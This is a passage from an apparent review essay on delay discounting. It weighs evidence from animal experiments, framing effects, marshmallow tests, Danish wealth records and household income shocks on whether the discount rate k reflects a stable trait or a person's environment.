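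The rats that preferred variable waits also ranked in much the same order on two tests about a month apart, with a correlation of .87. The researchers shortened the fixed wait until each rat was indifferent between it and the variable wait. For example, a rat that treats a fixed 5 seconds as equal to a gamble between 2 and 18 seconds has a k of 0.36 per second. Both options give the same amount of reward, so a rat can't seem impatient merely because it cares little about larger rewards.

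As with the rats that discounted food and water, differences in circumstances can hardly explain these rankings, which counts against the strictest version of the environmental view. But the lasting difference between animals may be in how precisely they time intervals rather than in how patient they are. Kirkpatrick and colleagues report a correlation of .73 between how imprecisely a rat judged intervals and how often it chose the smaller, sooner reward. In the variable-wait experiments, too, rats with more precise timing discounted less.

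Breeding and upbringing both somewhat affect how rats choose between sooner and later rewards. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that Lewis rats, an inbred strain, chose the sooner reward more often than Wistar rats did. In another experiment, they raised some rats alone in small bare cages and others in large cages with companions and new toys every day. After 30 days, the isolated rats were slightly more likely to choose one pellet after 10 seconds over two after 30. When both delays were 30 seconds, the isolated rats chose the two pellets more often than the others did. Isolation therefore also changed how they responded to amounts, so it would be too simple to say that it raised their k. The experiment does show that early conditions can have a lasting effect on choice, as the learned-expectation reading requires, though the effect was small.

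### Hayden's conclusion and a reply from rats

Benjamin Hayden, who took part in the monkey experiments, reviewed the animal literature in 2016 and concluded that very little of it shows impulsivity. In his view, animals may discount only weakly, or even maximise their long-term rate of reward, but fail to fully account for the wait after the reward. Standard tasks would then greatly overestimate discounting. Hayden also suggested that the hyperbolic shape shared by human and animal curves might be a coincidence. Vanderveldt, Oliveira and Green, in *Delay discounting*, instead stress that a hyperboloid describes discounting well across species and situations. The two positions are compatible because different processes can produce similar curves.

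Animals aren't always impatient. In *Subjective costs drive overly patient foraging strategies in rats*, rats could accept or refuse food that came with a delay, and they often accepted long delays when they would have earned more by refusing them. Neither foraging theory nor discounting predicted this, but a model that included a cost for turning food down did.

*Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* (Kane, Bornstein and colleagues, 2019) is the most thorough reply to Hayden. The rats pressed a lever for sugar water in patches that gradually depleted, and they stayed too long in almost every condition. In one experiment, each harvest took 15 seconds. Moving three of those seconds from after the reward to before it made no difference to the rate of intake, but the rats left more than two harvests earlier. Impatience and neglect of the wait after the reward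 both predict this, so Kane and colleagues lengthened only that wait, from 3 seconds to 12. The rats again left earlier, as they should have, and their overstaying did not reliably increase, so they had evidently noticed the wait.

The same rats then chose between two options. In one version, a longer wait before the large reward lowered the rate of intake. In the other, a shorter wait afterwards kept the rate the same. A rat that maximised its long-term rate would ignore the wait before the reward in the second version, and a rat that ignored the wait afterwards would respond equally in both. The rats responded about 60% as strongly in the second version as in the first. They took some account of the wait afterwards, but disliked waiting for a reward even when waiting did not lower their rate of intake.

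Kane and colleagues explain the rats' behavior in both tasks with a curve that averages a steep and a shallow exponential, which fitted each task better than Mazur's hyperbola did. They also tested whether a curve fitted to one task could predict behavior in the other. For three of the eight rats, the foraging curve predicted two-way choices better than a curve fitted to other two-way choices did. Transfer was worse in the opposite direction, since the two-way choice curve predicted foraging less well than the foraging curve did for all eight rats.

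The researchers had suspected that earlier studies failed to connect the tasks because their models counted only the next reward. Counting all later rewards improved the fit to two-way choices and lowered the estimated discount rates. But for six of the eight rats, the resulting curve predicted foraging worse than the curve fitted by counting only the next reward. The rats seem to have a real preference for early rewards in both tasks, but its estimated strength depends on how far ahead the researcher assumes they look.

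## Experiments that change the risk, timing or wording of a choice

Researchers can't control a student's surroundings the way they control a rat's, but they can break a promise to someone, make time scarce for half an hour, or reword the same question. The environment reading predicts that k will change with the risk and the timing, but gives no reason to expect k to change with the wording.

### Broken promises

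Adamou and colleagues object that the hazard accounts add uncertainty to a problem in which both payments are explicitly certain, and accept such explanations only where the risk left out of the problem matters in reality. That risk does seem to matter to respondents. In 2007 Patak and Reynolds asked people how certain they were of receiving the delayed rewards in a discounting questionnaire. People felt less certain the longer the delay, and those with stronger doubts tended to discount more steeply. This fits Sozou's model, in which k is the hazard a person expects. But impatient people could also have come up with doubts about the larger sum to justify taking the smaller one.

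Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013), in *Rational Snacking*, gave some children reason to doubt an adult's promises. They gave 28 children aged three to five poor art supplies and asked them to wait for better ones. The adult returned with the better supplies for half of the children and with an apology for the other half, then did the same with stickers. Each child then got a marshmallow and could earn a second by leaving the first uneaten for 15 minutes. Nine of the 14 children with the reliable adult waited the full 15 minutes, compared with one of the 14 with the unreliable adult. The average wait was about 12 minutes with the reliable adult and 3 minutes with the unreliable one.

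If a child learns as Sozou's model requires, two broken promises can greatly lower the child's expectation of getting the second marshmallow. Suppose the child arrives with the equivalent of one broken promise in 30 minutes of waiting, and the first two waits take five minutes together. The child should then put the chance of getting the second marshmallow at 35/50, or 70%, if the adult keeps both promises, and at 0.7³, or 34%, if the adult breaks both.

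But children would have kept the first marshmallow even if the promise of a second was broken. Waiting through 15 minutes of temptation gave them a 70% or a 34% chance of one extra marshmallow. A child who didn't mind the temptation should have waited in both cases. The broken promises made waiting less worthwhile, but children must already have disliked waiting to some extent.

It is also hard to tell how widely the children applied the lesson, since they may have learned only that this particular adult was unreliable. Some may have been upset about the crayons. With 14 children in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain, though a gap as wide as nine children to one would rarely arise by chance.

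Keren and Roelofsma (1995), in *Immediacy and Certainty in Intertemporal Choice*, offered people a choice between 100 Dutch guilders on one date and 110 guilders four weeks later. In some versions, they told people that either payment had only a 50% chance of being made. The table gives the share who chose the 100 guilders.

| | Now or in 4 weeks | In 26 or 30 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Both payments certain | 82% | 37% |
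| Each payment has a 50% chance | 39% | 33% |

Giving both payments a 50% chance made people far more patient when the 100 guilders was immediate, but hardly changed their choices otherwise. It should not affect the choice at all, because it halves the expected value of both payments. Much of the attraction of immediate money therefore seems to be its certainty, as Saito's and Halevy's explanations of preference reversal require. Risk that comes with waiting raises k, but in this experiment a risk that applied to both payments nearly removed the extra appeal of immediate money. How strongly people respond to losing certainty is a characteristic of theirs, so the environment doesn't fully explain even this result.

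### Learning how long to wait

In *Decision Makers Calibrate Behavioral Persistence on the Basis of Time-Interval Experience*, McGuire and Kable (2012) studied a kind of giving up that looks like weak will. People waited for a reward without knowing when it would come, and could quit at any time to start a new round. Because the session had a fixed length, waiting in vain cost them money. In one group, all delays up to a maximum were equally likely. In the other, most delays were short but a few were very long.

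An invented example shows why these groups should behave differently. If all delays up to 12 seconds are equally likely, the average remaining wait is six seconds at the start and three seconds after six have passed, so anyone who was right to begin waiting should continue. Suppose instead that 80% of rewards come after two seconds and the rest after a minute. The average wait is 13.6 seconds at the start, but after three seconds without a reward, another 57 remain, and starting a new round is usually better.

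People did wait longer in the first group than in the second, and they learned to do so within a single session. A person in the second group who began to wait and then gave up was responding sensibly to new information about the delay, even though this would look like a preference reversal. The experiment also indicates how fast people learn such expectations, which the learned-expectation reading usually leaves unspecified. It doesn't show that these expectations carry over to other choices, as they would have to if they were the source of a lasting k.

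In *Humans Can Adopt Optimal Discounting Strategy under Real-Time Constraints*, Schweighofer and colleagues (2006) designed a task in which they could calculate the discount rate that would earn the most in total. People chose repeatedly between a small reward soon and a large one later. The delays changed from round to round, and a long wait left less time for further rounds. Most participants discounted exponentially rather than hyperbolically, at a rate comparable to the optimal one.

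The exponential suits such a task because the longest extra wait worth accepting for the larger reward does not depend on the delay to the smaller one. Suppose the rewards are always 5 and 20 points, and a person earns 1.5 points a second on average. In ten seconds the person would earn 15 points, the difference between the rewards. The person should therefore take the 20 points whenever the extra wait is under ten seconds, however long the 5 points take to arrive. An exponential discounter with a k of 0.139 per second follows the same rule, because a reward's value then falls to a quarter in ten seconds. On a hyperbola, the acceptable extra wait grows by three seconds for every second of delay to the smaller reward, so at long delays the person wastes time waiting for the larger one.

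Participants could have produced the exponential curve just by weighing the extra points against the extra seconds. The result still supports the view that discounting depends on the decision environment, because people whose questionnaire answers would normally follow a hyperbola adopted a different curve when the task rewarded it. A stronger test would give the same people several tasks, each with a different best discount rate, and check whether their k changed to match.

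Tasks with real waiting also have problems. *Experience Matters* points out that earlier versions for people, unlike animal tasks, had no pause after the choice, so choosing the sooner reward could also bring the next round sooner. Scores on one such task agreed poorly with scores on an ordinary discounting questionnaire and were highly correlated with how easily people got bored.

### Delaying both payments

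If k is one over the horizon, as the growth model implies for additive wealth and an adaptive time frame, then delaying both payments further should make people more patient by a known amount. In *Temporal Discounting When the Choice Is Between Two Delayed Rewards*, Green, Myerson and Macaux (2005) found that adding the same delay to both rewards made people's discounting shallower. However, a fixed personal k and a choice gap both predict a change in this direction, so the size of the change matters more.

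Read, Frederick and colleagues (2005), in *Four Score and Seven Years from Now*, provide data for checking this. They asked 89 students and staff at the London School of Economics to choose between two future payments, and a computer adjusted one of the sums until the person was indifferent. The researchers calculated a yearly discount factor (the share of a payment's value that remains after a year's delay) from each answer. The payments were three months apart for some people and nine for others, and the horizon, or delay before the earlier payment, varied. The table shows what a k of 1/H predicts.

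| Time between payments | Horizon | Value of £1,000 from the later date at the earlier date | Yearly discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month | £250 | 0.004 |
| 3 months | 4 months | £571 | 0.11 |
| 3 months | 7 months | £700 | 0.24 |
| 3 months | 10 months | £769 | 0.35 |
| 9 months | 3 months | £250 | 0.16 |
| 9 months | 12 months | £571 | 0.47 |
| 9 months | 21 months | £700 | 0.62 |
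| 9 months | 30 months | £769 | 0.71 |

The average yearly discount factors that Read and colleagues observed were between about 0.4 and 0.8. The pure 1/H rule therefore predicts far too much impatience at short horizons. Under that rule, people would accept £250 in one month instead of £1,000 in four. At a yearly factor of 0.4, the impatient end of the observed range, they would want about £795 in one month.

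The formula fits much better with a second interval added. If k is 1/(m + H) and the choice gap m is 11 months, all eight predictions fall between 0.41 and 0.77. A lasting personal k of 1/11 per month fits equally well, as the earlier algebra implies.

In one experiment, some participants read that a payment would come "in 4 months" or "in 7 months", and their discount factors rose strongly with the horizon, as hyperbolic discounting predicts. Others read calendar dates for nearly the same times, and their discount factors showed no trend, as if they applied one constant rate. *Valuing the future at different temporal points* (2023) confirmed the pattern for both gains and losses. Delaying both payments lowered the discount rate when the question gave the wait in units such as months, but not when it gave dates. Since the horizon is the same length either way, a longer horizon can't by itself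 make people more patient.

### Growing wealth

Nobody seems to have tested growth-rate discounting directly. The obvious experiment would offer the same people guaranteed payments at known times while their wealth grew additively on one day and multiplicatively on another. Adamou and colleagues suggest a similar experiment, and Tannira and Bettencourt add theory but no experiment on people. Defenders of the growth model rely on two pieces of indirect evidence.

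Suppose a fair coin toss adds 50% to a person's wealth on heads and takes away 40% on tails. On average one toss multiplies wealth by 1.05, but a head and a tail together multiply it by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so someone who keeps playing will almost surely be ruined. A person who wants the fastest growth over time should maximise the average logarithm of wealth when gains and losses multiply wealth, but should maximise average wealth and ignore risk when they only add to it.

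*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people switch between these rules. On each of two days, 18 participants received 1,000 Danish kroner, or about $155. They first watched images that changed this sum, by fixed amounts on one day (additive) and by fixed proportions on the other (multiplicative). Then they made 312 choices between pairs of images, knowing that each image in the chosen pair had an even chance of taking effect. At the end of the day, the researchers applied ten of the outcomes to each person's money. They measured risk aversion on a scale where 0 means ignoring risk and 1 means maximising the logarithm of wealth. Average risk aversion rose by 1.00 from the additive to the multiplicative day (95% interval 0.83 to 1.17), almost exactly as predicted. Every participant was closer to the growth-maximising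 pattern than to an unchanging attitude to risk.

This is impressive for 18 people, but the additive day fits less well than the average suggests. In the 25 choices where the two rules disagreed, participants followed the logarithmic rule 72% of the time on the multiplicative day, as they should have, and 49% on the additive day, when they should have avoided it. The shift could also come from a simpler strategy, in which someone ranks the images from worst to best and treats the steps between them as equal. If the steps are equal in kroner on one day and in percentage terms on the other, that person will look like a growth maximiser on both. Most importantly, participants chose only between risks, not between dates, so the result indicates that attitudes to risk depend on how wealth grows, but doesn't show whether k does too.

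The second piece of evidence, which does involve time, comes from *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries*, where Berman and Kirstein (2021) consider payments of a known size at an unknown date. Suppose a person can have $100 in five months, or toss a coin to get it in either one month or nine. An exponential discounter with a discount rate (k) of 0.1 per month values the sure date at $61 and the coin toss at $66, and should toss the coin. A hyperbolic discounter should too, because under both kinds of discounting a reward gains more value from arriving four months early than it loses from arriving four months late. A person who maximises long-run growth should be indifferent, because if the choice were repeated endlessly, both options would bring in $100 every five months on average.

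Berman and Kirstein reanalysed two sets of earlier experiments, one with 55 economics undergraduates and the other with 196 students and 156 people recruited online. Standard discounting predicts that people will prefer uncertain dates, but participants did not do so consistently, and many preferred the sure date. On average, participants had no preference when the two theories' growth rates were close, and they became more likely to choose the less risky date as the rates moved apart.

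That counts against standard discounting, but growth maximisation doesn't predict a preference for sure dates either. It comes closer to the data only because it predicts indifference, which lies between standard discounting's prediction and what many people chose. The participants also didn't face endlessly repeated choices. Berman and Kirstein describe choices for which the theories would make directly conflicting predictions, but experiments using those choices were still being planned in 2021.

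### Dates and zeros

The students in London who read dates were less hyperbolic and also more patient. Read and colleagues had also found greater patience with dates in four earlier experiments. A typical question offered £370 on September 26, 2003 or £450 on June 25, 2004, and other participants saw the same choice with delays of 4 and 13 months. The table gives the share of answers for the larger, later payment.

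| Version of the experiment | Participants | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary money | 86 | 59% | 27% |
| Participants filled in a missing sum or time | 160 | 48% | 24% |
| Real payments for two participants | 59 | 65% | 22% |
| Imaginary money, with other sums and times | 88 | 40% | 19% |

A third group in the first experiment saw the delays in weeks and chose the later payment 19% of the time. If log k is normally distributed, the difference between 27% (months) and 59% (dates) is about 0.8 standard deviations, which would make the median student who read dates more patient than about 80% of those who read months. With real payments the shift was larger, nearly 1.2 standard deviations.

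Read and colleagues give good reasons to doubt one reply that a defender of the hazard accounts could make, that a promise with a date sounds more reliable. A delay in weeks is more precise than one in months, but it did not make people more patient. In the last experiment in the table, a further group saw both the date and the number of months, and only 21% of their answers favoured the later payment, although adding "in 20 months" to a date hardly makes a promise less definite.

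Dates may seem closer than the equivalent delays. Bröder and Krauß (2026), in *Nailing Down the Perceptual Explanation of the Date/Delay Effect in Temporal Discounting*, gave people six seconds to judge which of two periods was shorter, for example "21 days" or "January 29". In the first study, with 140 people, a period seemed 17% shorter when described by its end date than when given in days. In the second, with 80 people, it seemed 7% shorter. Bröder and Krauß trust the second figure more because that study compared a wider range of periods. They leave open whether the bias is big enough to explain the effect on choices.

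The bias looks much too small to account for the effect of dates. Making every delay seem 7% shorter has the same effect as lowering k by 7%, so it changes the choices only of people who were already close to indifferent. For the choice between £370 and £450, the switching point is a k of 0.027 per month, and the bias would raise it to 0.029. Yet 60% of the students chose the £450 when they read dates and 29% when they read months. For the bias to explain that gap, almost a third of them would need a k between 0.027 and 0.029, although k varies between students by factors of hundreds. Even a bias of 17% would raise the switching point only to 0.032.

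Differences in time perception don't explain much of people's rank order in discounting either. *Quantifying the contribution of individual variation in timing to delay-discounting* compared the same people's discounting over seconds and over days. Adjusting for how each person judged short intervals didn't significantly strengthen the correlation between the two measures.

A better explanation may be that people compare the numbers they are shown. Sixteen months is more than five times as long as three, whereas August 29, 2003 and September 24, 2004 look rather alike. This would also explain why discounting is hyperbolic only when times are given as delays. Eleven and twelve months seem more similar than one and two months, but two dates five weeks apart look no more similar in 2005 than in 2004.

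The wording of the delay also affects discounting. DeHart et al. (2015) found in *The effects of the framing of time on delay discounting* that college students discounted less with dates than with ordinary calendar units, and more when the wait was given in days. The order of the questions can also affect the results. Willis-Moore et al. (2024) found in *Recent Experience Affects Delay Discounting* that dates lowered discounting only in people who had first answered questions with delays.

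Explicitly stating the zero payments in a choice can make people more patient. Questionnaires normally offer options such as "$4.30 today" or "$7.50 in 22 days", without mentioning that each pays nothing on the other date. *The Beauty of the Zero* describes the effect of rewriting them as "$4.30 today and $0 in 22 days" or "$0 today and $7.50 in 22 days". The original experiment found that this reduced discounting by 0.84 standard deviations, and three later studies with 2,440 people in total found a reduction of 0.52. Adding "$0 in 22 days" to the sooner payment seems to matter most, perhaps because it reminds people of what they are giving up.

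The effect may be smaller than this. In *Stuck in Time*, an experiment on imagined losses of income, the added zeros accounted for 1.2% to 2.4% of the variation in log k. For two groups of equal size, that is a difference of 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. Other experiments with the Monetary Choice Questionnaire found no overall effect.

Stating the interest rate changes the pattern of discounting as well as the level of k. When researchers have told people the later payment's rate of return, the magnitude effect has shrunk sharply, and people have discounted somewhat more steeply over longer periods, the opposite of what hyperbolic discounting predicts. Each of these rewordings leaves the sums, waits and risks unchanged.

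### Hyperbolas without any waiting

Read and colleagues also compared dates with delays in a question that didn't involve rewards. They told students at MIT that a baby boy was 12 weeks old and weighed 13 pounds, and asked what he would weigh later. Students who imagined him at 36 weeks guessed 29.3 pounds on average, while those who imagined him on May 5, about the same time, guessed 24.7. Patience can't explain the difference, because nobody was waiting for anything. Discounting tasks may likewise partly measure how people calculate.

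Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, asked people to value both delayed payments and immediate payments that required similar calculations. For instance, an immediate payment might start at $100 and shrink by 4% twelve times in a row, with whatever is left payable today. Finding the correct value, about $61, takes arithmetic but no patience. A person who made no mistakes would produce an exponential curve, but the participants' answers followed almost the same hyperbolic pattern as when the payments were delayed.

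The table shows how imprecision can change the shape of the discount curve. Its hypothetical person would value each payment by taking off exactly 4% a month, but is unsure of the arithmetic and so gives an answer halfway between the exact value and $50.

| Months, or number of reductions | Exact value of $100 | Answer | Constant monthly loss that would give this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $96 | $73 | 27% |
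| 12 | $61 | $56 | 5% |
| 24 | $38 | $44 | 3% |
| 60 | $9 | $29 | 2% |

The person applied the same discount rate throughout but didn't trust the result. A researcher who saw only the answers would infer extreme impatience about the first month and great patience about the fifth year.

Two further results suggest that something like this happens with real delays. People whose choices were less consistent, or who were less sure of their answers, discounted more hyperbolically. Making the problem harder made the discount curve more hyperbolic. In related work, Enke and Graeber found in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. People with a firm preference for early money should have less reason to follow such advice.

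These findings complicate the trait interpretation because a person's uncertainty about arithmetic may last as long as a personality trait. Such lasting uncertainty would make k stable on retests and could help explain its genetic correlation with intelligence. A stable k could then partly reflect how well people handle compound percentages rather than how much they mind waiting. Thorpe and colleagues' analysis limits this explanation, since some of k's genetic links to health remained after they adjusted for education and cognition.

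The environment reading faces at least as serious a problem. Its supporters derive the hyperbola from choice gaps, horizons and hazards, and treat the curve's good fit as evidence for their view. In Enke and colleagues' task without delays, the payment is certain and immediate, so none of those explanations applies, but the curve looks nearly the same. A hyperbola in someone's answers is therefore poor evidence that a waiting time or a risk produced it. And if imprecision inflates k at short delays, 1/k won't equal any interval in the person's life, even if they are trying to take account of one.

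These results don't rule out either view, though. Different processes can produce similar average curves in two tasks, and the task without delays doesn't show that people are indifferent to real ones. Pigeons and monkeys also discount hyperbolically without calculating percentages, although imprecise timing might have a similar effect on their choices. Complexity also explains the curve's shape better than its level. The complexity explanation predicts that someone who is unsure will give a middling answer, but it can't easily explain why children wait less time when the adult promising a reward has already broken two promises.

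### How far k moves, and whether people keep their ranks

Researchers have found many ways to lower k. Scholten, Scheres and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, reviewed 98 studies with 151 experiments on people aged 12 or older. They considered exercises in thinking about the future the most promising, followed by training in mindfulness or acceptance. In one experiment with 317 people, a financial education course lowered discounting, but an abnormal psychology course didn't. The review included only studies that set out to lower the discounting of money, so it can't show how easily k rises.

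Scholten and colleagues describe two experiments, with 102 and 348 people, in which training in mindful eating lowered the discounting of food but not of money. The training therefore probably did not change a general disposition to wait. We would expect this result if much of a person's discounting is specific to the type of reward.

Rung and Madden's 2018 meta-analysis covers similar research and includes experiments with animals. According to *The problems with delay discounting*, a critical review, Rung and Madden found that many techniques work, by widely varying amounts, but that it is unclear how they work or whether they make people less impulsive more broadly. *The problems with delay discounting* adds that superficial features of the task can change k, so a lower k after treatment needs close inspection. Giving delays as dates instead of months shifted students' discounting by 0.8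 standard deviations without any treatment, and a clinic that changed its questionnaire between visits could mistake such a shift for recovery.

Acute stress has little visible effect on delay discounting. Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024), in *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, pooled 14 comparisons from 11 studies in which researchers put people under stress, for instance by having them hold a hand in icy water or give a speech to a panel. The average difference from unstressed people was −0.18 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.57 to 0.20. It made no difference whether the stress was physical or social, or whether the money was real. The interval is too wide to rule out a moderate effect, but stress doesn't change k as reliably as many accounts of bad decisions assume.

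An earlier meta-analysis of 16 studies, published in 2014, found a moderate to large link between stress and discounting. However, most of those studies didn't induce stress, and many compared people using questionnaires about stress in their lives. Both results could be right if a stressful life goes with a high k but fifteen minutes of stress has little effect on it. The learned-expectation reading predicts this pattern, because people would learn from a hard life, but not from a brief stressor such as ice water, that promises fail. But a lasting trait that leads people into stressful lives would produce the same pattern.

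Scholten and colleagues argue that k changes a great deal with context while people's relative positions stay highly stable. The evidence for these two claims mostly comes from different studies. Read and colleagues showed each student only one wording, so we can't tell from their experiments whether the students who were most patient when the wording used dates would also have been the most patient when it used months. In an online experiment, the same people answered both versions, and dates made the biggest difference to those who had discounted most steeply. This would shrink the differences between people's discount rates without necessarily changing their rank order.

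A high correlation between k before and after a treatment can hide large differences in how people respond to it. Suppose the earlier invented test, with its retest correlation of .75, is given before and after a treatment that lowers log k by 0.35 on average, which more than halves k. Suppose also that the effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.35 and is unrelated to their initial k. About one person in six then gets no benefit or becomes more impatient, while for another one in six, k falls to a fifth or less of its initial value. The correlation between the two tests falls only from .75 to .69. Researchers who looked only at people's ranks would find k almost as stable as without the treatment, and would miss the people it had made more impatient.

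## Income, shocks and credit outside the laboratory

In 1996, Green, Myerson and colleagues found that older adults with low incomes discounted more steeply than either older or younger adults with high incomes, while the two high-income groups hardly differed. Most later studies have also found that poorer people discount more steeply. In *Age, income, and the discounting of delayed and probabilistic rewards*, Wan, Myerson and colleagues (2026) studied 427 Americans aged 35 or over and found a correlation of .27 between household income and the area under the indifference points, meaning that people with higher incomes tended to discount less.

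This pattern could arise because patient people save more (the trait reading) or because poverty makes people take money sooner (the environment reading). A third factor, such as schooling or parents' wealth, may also affect both patience and income.

A survey that measures income and k on the same day can't separate these explanations. Measuring patience decades before wealth at least rules out that the later wealth caused the earlier patience. Following the same people through financially good and bad months shows whether money changes k, since their genes, parents and schooling stay the same.

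### Patience and wealth in Denmark

In *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality*, Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2020) linked experimental results to Danish tax records. Their 3,620 participants, aged about 37 on average, divided ten blocks of money between a payment in 8 weeks and one in 16 weeks. Each block allocated to the later date grew by 5% to 25%, depending on the question. The researchers measured patience as the average share of blocks a person allocated to the later date.

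From 2001 to 2015, the most patient third ranked 6 to 7 percentiles higher in wealth than the least patient third. The gap between the most and least educated thirds was about as large, and the gap between people with the richest and poorest parents was about twice as large. The correlation between patience and wealth rank was only about .11, so patience accounted for roughly 1% of the variation in rank.

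Epper and colleagues then adjusted for 70 variables, covering education, school grades, income, attitudes to risk, parents' wealth and the participants' own wealth at 18. Three quarters of the association remained, so a third factor is less likely to explain all of it, though the 70 variables may not include every important factor. As in the genetic studies, adjusting for education may also remove part of the effect of patience.

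The researchers used a 1973 survey to check whether wealth had caused patience. It asked 2,548 people aged 18 to 21 to choose between a job with an average salary from the start, one with a low salary for two years and a high one later, and one with a very low salary for four years and a very high one later. By 2001, those who had chosen the longest wait ranked almost 8 percentiles higher in wealth than those who had chosen the average salary. Adjusting for education, income and early wealth reduced the gap to about 3 percentiles.

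Wealth in 2001 can't have caused an answer given in 1973, but parents' wealth could have. A 19-year-old whose parents will pay the rent can afford four years on a very low salary. Danish records don't identify the parents of most people born that early, so Epper and colleagues could not adjust for parental wealth in this group. Some respondents may also have answered according to their career plans. A future surgeon would choose the third job and later become rich.

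Income might predict discounting only from a certain age. Wan and colleagues found no reliable correlation between the two among Americans under 35, and suggest that parental support makes young people's own incomes a poor guide to how short of money they are. The Danish records suggest another possible reason, which is that many patient young people are still studying or have only just started work. The most patient participants had lower incomes than the others at 18, but by 40 they ranked about seven percentiles higher than the least patient.

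### Should k simply equal the interest rate?

If k settles at the market interest rate for anyone who can borrow and save, it can't measure their patience. Economists including Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (*Time Discounting and Time Preference*, 2002) have raised this problem. *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences* (Dean and Sautmann, 2020) shows that the problem arises even if people never borrow against the experimenter's later payment.

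Two people each earn 3 units of money this year and 3 next year, and can borrow at no interest. For both, each year's satisfaction is proportional to the logarithm of that year's spending, so an extra unit is worth one divided by what they already spend that year. The first person cares equally about both years and spends 3 in each. The second gives next year's satisfaction half the weight of this year's, so borrows 1, spends 4 this year and has 2 left for next year.

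An experimenter now offers each of them a tiny sum, either this year or next. To the second person, an extra unit is worth 1/4 this year. Next year it would be worth 1/2, but they give next year half the weight, so that also comes to 1/4. Both people are therefore indifferent between getting the sum this year and getting it next year, and both have a k of zero. The second person's impatience has already affected their spending and doesn't show in their answers.

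In practice, most people don't answer this way. In the Danish experiment, even the lowest return on offer was equivalent to about 32% a year. Anyone with money in the bank should have left every block for the later date and lived on savings in the meantime. About 61% of participants had liquid assets worth more than a month's income, but only 19% left every block every time. At least two in five participants therefore took some money early when they could have waited at no real cost.

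Epper and colleagues attribute this to narrow bracketing, in which people treat the experimenter's offer separately from the rest of their finances. They also adjusted for the interest rate each person faced and for returns on shares. Among people with more than a month's income in liquid assets, the wealth gap between the least and most patient fell from 11 percentiles to 8, so differences in interest rates don't explain most of it.

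Narrow bracketing helps the trait reading, because k can then reflect something about the person even in a country where everyone has a bank account. But people's finances could still affect k, since someone who never compares the offer with a bank rate may still want the money sooner when rent is due.

### The same people in better and worse times

Krupka and Stephens (2013), in *The stability of measured time preferences*, used a survey that followed American households through the rising inflation of the 1970s. The measured discount rates moved with inflation and household income. Krupka and Stephens conclude that survey questions about time preference measure the interest rate a household faces rather than its pure time preference.

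Inflation, at least, can change k without changing patience. If someone wants 5% more goods for waiting a year, and prices rise by 10% over that year, they need 15.5% more dollars. Everyone's k can rise this way while their rank order stays the same.

By contrast, Meier and Sprenger (2015) found in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences* that changes in people's choices between sooner and later payments were unrelated to changes in their income or family size. They questioned people at a free tax-preparation centre in a low-income part of Boston in 2007 and 2008. Participants chose between $50 later and a smaller sum sooner, and one in ten received a payment based on their answers. Among the 203 people with usable answers in both years, choices in the first year correlated at .46 with choices in the second.

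Over the year, income rose by at least 30% for 27% of these people and fell by at least 30% for 17%. Yet the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of income. An extra $10,000, about half the group's average income, was associated with a rise of 3 percentage points in the share of patient choices, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 10 points. The questions were also rather insensitive, because about 40% of people in the full sample always took the sooner payment or always took the later one, and their k could change a good deal without changing their answers.

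Annual income may also be the wrong measure. A person who loses a job in April and finds another in June may be desperate in May but comfortable by the end of the year. Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) studied a much shorter period by randomly assigning low-income American households to take a survey just before or just after payday. Those who took it before payday were more inclined to favour immediate money, but no more inclined to put off work in a real-effort task. Running short of cash therefore seems to have changed how people valued early cash, but not how much they cared about the present in general.

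Dean and Sautmann followed 1,013 households in Bamako, Mali, for three weeks. Each week the head of the household chose between an immediate payment of 50 to 400 CFA francs and 300 francs (about $0.60) a week later. None of the households had a savings account or a salaried job when they joined the programme, so credit was presumably hard to get. The table gives the predictions of four accounts for how k changes with a household's finances.

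| Household's situation | More savings | A windfall | Illness, theft or damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the offer separately from its finances | No change | No change | No change |
| Can borrow and save freely at one rate | No change | No change | No change |
| Can't borrow or save at all | No change | k falls | k rises |
| Pays a higher rate the more it borrows | k falls | k falls | k rises |

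The results fitted the last row. Households became more patient after receiving money whose timing they couldn't control, such as rent or a formal transfer, and less patient after an illness, theft or breakage. They were also more patient when they had saved more, but this result is less certain because the survey did not record cash kept at home. Dean and Sautmann compared each household only with itself, so lasting differences between households in patience or schooling can't explain the changes.

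But the changes were small. With k measured per week, a person requires 1 + k francs a week later for each franc given up. The average k was between 3.5 and 3.8. A windfall of $100, more than three times the typical household's weekly income, lowered k by about 0.4, and an adverse event raised it by about 0.3. Households' choices also correlated at about .7 from week to week. Random variation in the answers and the coarse list of payments may have hidden part of the effect, but temporary shocks seem to explain only a small part of the differences between households.

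Dean and Sautmann list five earlier studies that found a link between people's finances and their discounting, including those by Krupka and Stephens and by Carvalho, Meier and Wang. They also list three that did not find one, including the study in Boston. Studies are more likely to find a link where money is short and researchers measure people's finances often.

### Different incomes, the same taste for the present

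If poverty raises k, it may do so without making people care less about the future. In 2021, Mell, Baumard and André proposed a model based on waiting costs, meaning what a person loses by not having a reward until it arrives. A poor person may lose more by waiting because an extra dollar is more useful to someone who has little money.

Suppose a tailor who sews by hand could spend $100 on a sewing machine and earn an extra $30 a month. Another tailor already has three machines and would earn only $2 a month more from another $100 of equipment. Both can resell the equipment for what they paid, and both spend the extra earnings as they come in. If c is the monthly return on each dollar, a sum V received now gives the tailor V(1 + cD) by the time a delay of D months has passed. The tailor is indifferent between V now and A later when

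V = A/(1 + cD).

This is Mazur's hyperbola with k equal to c, so the first tailor has a k of 0.30 per month and the second a k of 0.02. Offered $100 now or $200 in six months, the first should take the $100, which will have yielded $280 by then. The second should wait, because $100 now would yield only $112. They have the same preferences and differ only in what they already own.

The model depends on the first tailor being unable to borrow. With a loan at 5% a month, the tailor could buy the machine immediately and still wait for the $200. An experimenter could test the model by offering some people such a loan. Their k should fall towards the loan's interest rate if waiting costs explain it, and stay the same if it reflects a fixed trait.

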